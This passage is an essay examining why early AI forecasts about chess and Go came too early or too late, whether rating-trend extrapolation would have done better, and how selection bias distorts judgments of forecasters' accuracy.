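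### Why the chess forecasts came too early

In his talk, Simon listed the programs behind his predictions. One could distinguish the letter O from the letter A, and the Logic Theorist could prove theorems. A computer was designing small electric motors for a manufacturer, and another played a fair game of checkers. Several more had been programmed with "the rudiments of chess". Simon warned that there were still very few successful examples, but he predicted that a computer would become world chess champion.

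These demonstrations were good evidence that computers could do more than arithmetic, but poor evidence of how far a chess program still had to go, because that also depends on how well champions play. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later became a computer scientist, recalls in a memoir on the Chessprogramming wiki that he laughed at the prediction. Nothing he had read about Newell and Simon's program, which had never played a tournament game, resembled the play of even a master.

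When Simon's ten-year forecast expired in 1967, the best program known from tournament play was Mac Hack, rated about 1400. IEEE Spectrum puts world-champion level at about 2900 on the same American scale. Under the Elo formula, that 1,500-point gap means Mac Hack would be expected to score one point in about 5,600 games against a player at that level.

Simon also missed how much each further ply would cost. With alpha-beta search, looking one ply deeper takes about six times as much work, and in Ken Thompson's experiments it added roughly 200 rating points. At that rate, 1,500 points would take 7.5 plies and

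$$6^{7.5} \approx 690{,}000$$

times as much computing. Hsu expected computers to become about a hundred times faster in ten years. At that pace, an increase of 690,000 times takes 29 years, which leads from 1967 to 1996.

The same calculation works for the bet. Levy's rating peaked at 2360, which was 960 points above Mac Hack's. That gap equals 4.8 plies, which would take about 19 years of hardware improvements to close. McCarthy and Michie bet that a computer would beat Levy within ten years, but it took 21.

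Both results are closer than the calculation justifies, because its two omissions partly offset each other. It ignores better methods, which helped the programs, and the shrinking value of each extra ply, which held them back. Simon could not have done this calculation in 1957, because Thompson did not measure the value of a ply until 1982. But Claude Shannon's figures from 1950 already showed how fast the work grows with each ply, and Simon was counting on selective search to avoid that growth.

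### Why the Go forecast came too late

Hut was right that a reasonably intelligent person could beat all the Go programs of 1997 after a few months of learning the game. Strong players could give those programs enormous handicaps. But Hut wrongly assumed that later programs would work in much the same way.

The New York Times calculated that a computer as fast as Deep Blue, looking seven moves ahead for each side in Go, would need a year and a half for a single move. Reducing that to three minutes would require a machine about 260,000 times as fast. If speed increased a hundredfold per decade, that would take 27 years, so the calculation was not a reason to expect a wait of a century.

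The more serious obstacle was the lack of an evaluation function, which faster computers could not supply. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said that a program had to play intelligently, like a person. His program recognised about 1,100 patterns and considered only five or ten moves at each turn. If programmers had to write all the necessary knowledge by hand, a hundred years was a reasonable guess. Nine years later, Monte Carlo tree search let programs judge positions without hand-written knowledge.

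Shannon wrote in a 1963 article, quoted by Muehlhauser, that technical forecasts were more often too conservative than too bold. People extend past trends and can't foresee sudden changes, so they predict faster trains, for example, but not the airplane.

Levy made the same mistake about chess. In 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, citing the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades. That same year, the Northwestern group gave up selective search in Chess 4.0. Their new method was conceptually older than the one it replaced, so someone watching for new ideas could easily have missed its importance. After the 1978 match, Levy admitted that his opponent was much stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. But he underestimated the computer again in 1996, saying before Kasparov's first match with Deep Blue that Kasparov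 could win 6–0 if he wanted to. Kasparov won the match but lost the first game.

Hsu avoided the mistake because he recognized it from chess. He noted that the leading Go programmers of 2007 belittled brute force just as chess experts had forty years earlier. He planned to prune the search tree until a Go program could look as far ahead as Deep Blue had. To determine which stones were safe at the end of each line, the program might have to search up to a million further positions, so the machine would need to be about a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from better chips, another factor of 100 from using hundreds of them, and a third factor of 100 from ten more years of hardware progress.

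AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later, but it evaluated positions with a learned network, whereas Hsu had meant to do so by calculation. Hsu was right that deep search could work in Go and that evaluating positions took the most computation. However, because AlphaGo was not the kind of machine he described, the accuracy of his date was partly luck.

### Would a trend line have done better?

We can test this with chess ratings. Prost says the best programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line, from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011. That line crosses 2900 in about 2003, between Deep Blue's victory and the matches that removed all doubt. But no one could draw the line until the end of the period, so a fair test has to use only the ratings that existed when the forecast was made.

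Each line used in the table runs from Mac Hack's rating of 1400 in 1967 through the rating of the best program in the forecast year, and continues to 2900.

| Year of forecast | Best program and approximate rating | Points gained per year | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack, 1400 | Unknown | None |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7, 2170 | 70 | 1988 |
| 1983 | Belle, 2200 | 50 | 1997 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought, 2500 | 52 | 1996 |

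The figure for Chess 4.7 comes from its match with Levy, in which it scored 25%, corresponding to a rating about 190 points below his. Belle had just reached master level, which starts at 2200 in the United States. The figure for Deep Thought is based on the assumption that a machine able to beat a grandmaster was about as strong as the weaker grandmasters, whose ratings begin around 2500.

All three lines were more accurate than Simon's forecast. The one from 1978 predicted ten years for something that took nineteen, a ratio of 1.9, and the later two were almost exactly right. Experts at the time were less certain. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel at a 1984 conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. By May 1990, the foreword to a collection on computer chess, with a preface by Ken Thompson, stated that beating Kasparov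 might take "a few years" but was inevitable, and a computer beat him seven years later.

The perfect score for 1983 is partly luck. Someone who used only the ratings from 1978 and 1983 would have found a gain of six points a year and put the champion's defeat around 2100. The ratings also come from different scales, and Chess 4.7's is based on six games. Deep Blue was probably ahead of the trend, since IBM paid for far more hardware than earlier teams had used. Simon could not have extrapolated from ratings in 1957 because chess programs had none.

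In Go, the handicaps that professionals gave to programs provide a similar measure. MoGo won with nine stones in 2008 and Zen with four in 2012. At that rate, handicaps would reach zero in 2015. Starting instead from Crazy Stone's win with seven stones in 2008 gives 2017. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui without a handicap in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later, so both forecasts look excellent.

Forecasts based on the trend in playing strength were right, but for the wrong reason. Zen, the leading program in 2012, was still losing to a strong amateur when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. The older programs had fallen behind the trend, and a new method made up the difference. In 1997 there was no usable trend, because the handicap a program needed depended mostly on whether its opponent knew its weaknesses. A trend could help forecasters only once Go programs had a method that improved steadily with more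 computing.

### Simon's verdict

In September 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that, in the same position, he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998).

The joke suggests that Simon knew how this would sound. But Berliner reports that in later conversations Simon seriously defended such predictions. He thought science needed them because they drew a field towards important goals, and he pointed to Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight.

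Simon was right that a computer could eventually beat a chess champion and prove an important theorem, which many educated people in 1957 doubted. But unlike Leonardo's drawings, all four of his predictions came with a deadline, "within ten years", and the two that can be dated took about four times that long or more. The chess prediction made an exception for rules barring computers from competition, but a program rated 1400 in 1967 was too weak to win the title even if the rules had let it compete.

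It is harder to say whether the predictions drew people towards the goal, but Simon certainly did. In 1967 he met Berliner and encouraged him to come to Carnegie Mellon University, where Berliner later helped to build the chess machine Hitech. Hsu and his colleagues built Deep Thought there too. Simon also hired the young chess player George Baylor to work on chess programs, and Baylor remembered him as "stuck with his prediction". But the machines that fulfilled the prediction relied on fast, exhaustive search, not on the imitation of human thinking that had made Simon optimistic. He would make the forecast again "for the same reasons", but those reasons had not led him to the right method or date.

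A goal can also be useful without being a good forecast. If a researcher announces a date to inspire colleagues, people planning around that date still need to know whether the researcher believes it.

### Why this record can't measure forecasters' accuracy

All the scored forecasts concern problems that machines went on to master, which makes optimists look better than they were. Suppose that someone in 1957 predicted that ten problems would each be mastered within ten years. Machines master five of them after twenty years, and the other five are still unsolved after seventy. The ratio of actual to predicted time is 2 for the mastered problems and at least 7 for the unsolved ones. The average for all ten is therefore at least 4.5, but a table of only the mastered problems would show an average of 2.

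The selection biases the comparison even more against pessimists. The table includes only problems that machines have mastered, so anyone who said "never" about one of them was bound to be wrong. Hubert Dreyfus's low expectations for chess and Go count against him, but the table has no place for a correct prediction that some other method would never work.

The table leaves out forecasts like those of I. J. Good, a British mathematician. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to take over scientific research and improve their own design would arrive in 1978. In 1970 he moved his date for an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, to 1994, give or take ten years. That period ended in 2004 without one. His first guess allowed 16 years, and 64 have now passed, so its ratio would be at least 4 even if such a machine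 appeared tomorrow.

The forecasts people remember are not a fair sample either. Most early AI papers gave no dates, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish their views. Some famous forecasts may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers complained that the reporter had invented quotations.

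Polls avoid some of these problems because they include people who would never have volunteered a forecast. In 1972 a poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered twenty years or less, 32% twenty to fifty years, and 42% more than fifty. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the median answer, fifty years, was further in the future than in almost all later surveys. So Simon and Good were not typical of their field, at least by 1972.

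A poll on a single distant goal still can't show how well experts forecast particular achievements. Testing that requires listing possible achievements in advance, asking experts for dates, and later scoring every item, including the ones that never happened. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) took the first two steps in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They listed hypothetical AI products and asked experts when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. Because they chose the products before anyone knew which would succeed, scoring a list like theirs would count the failures too.
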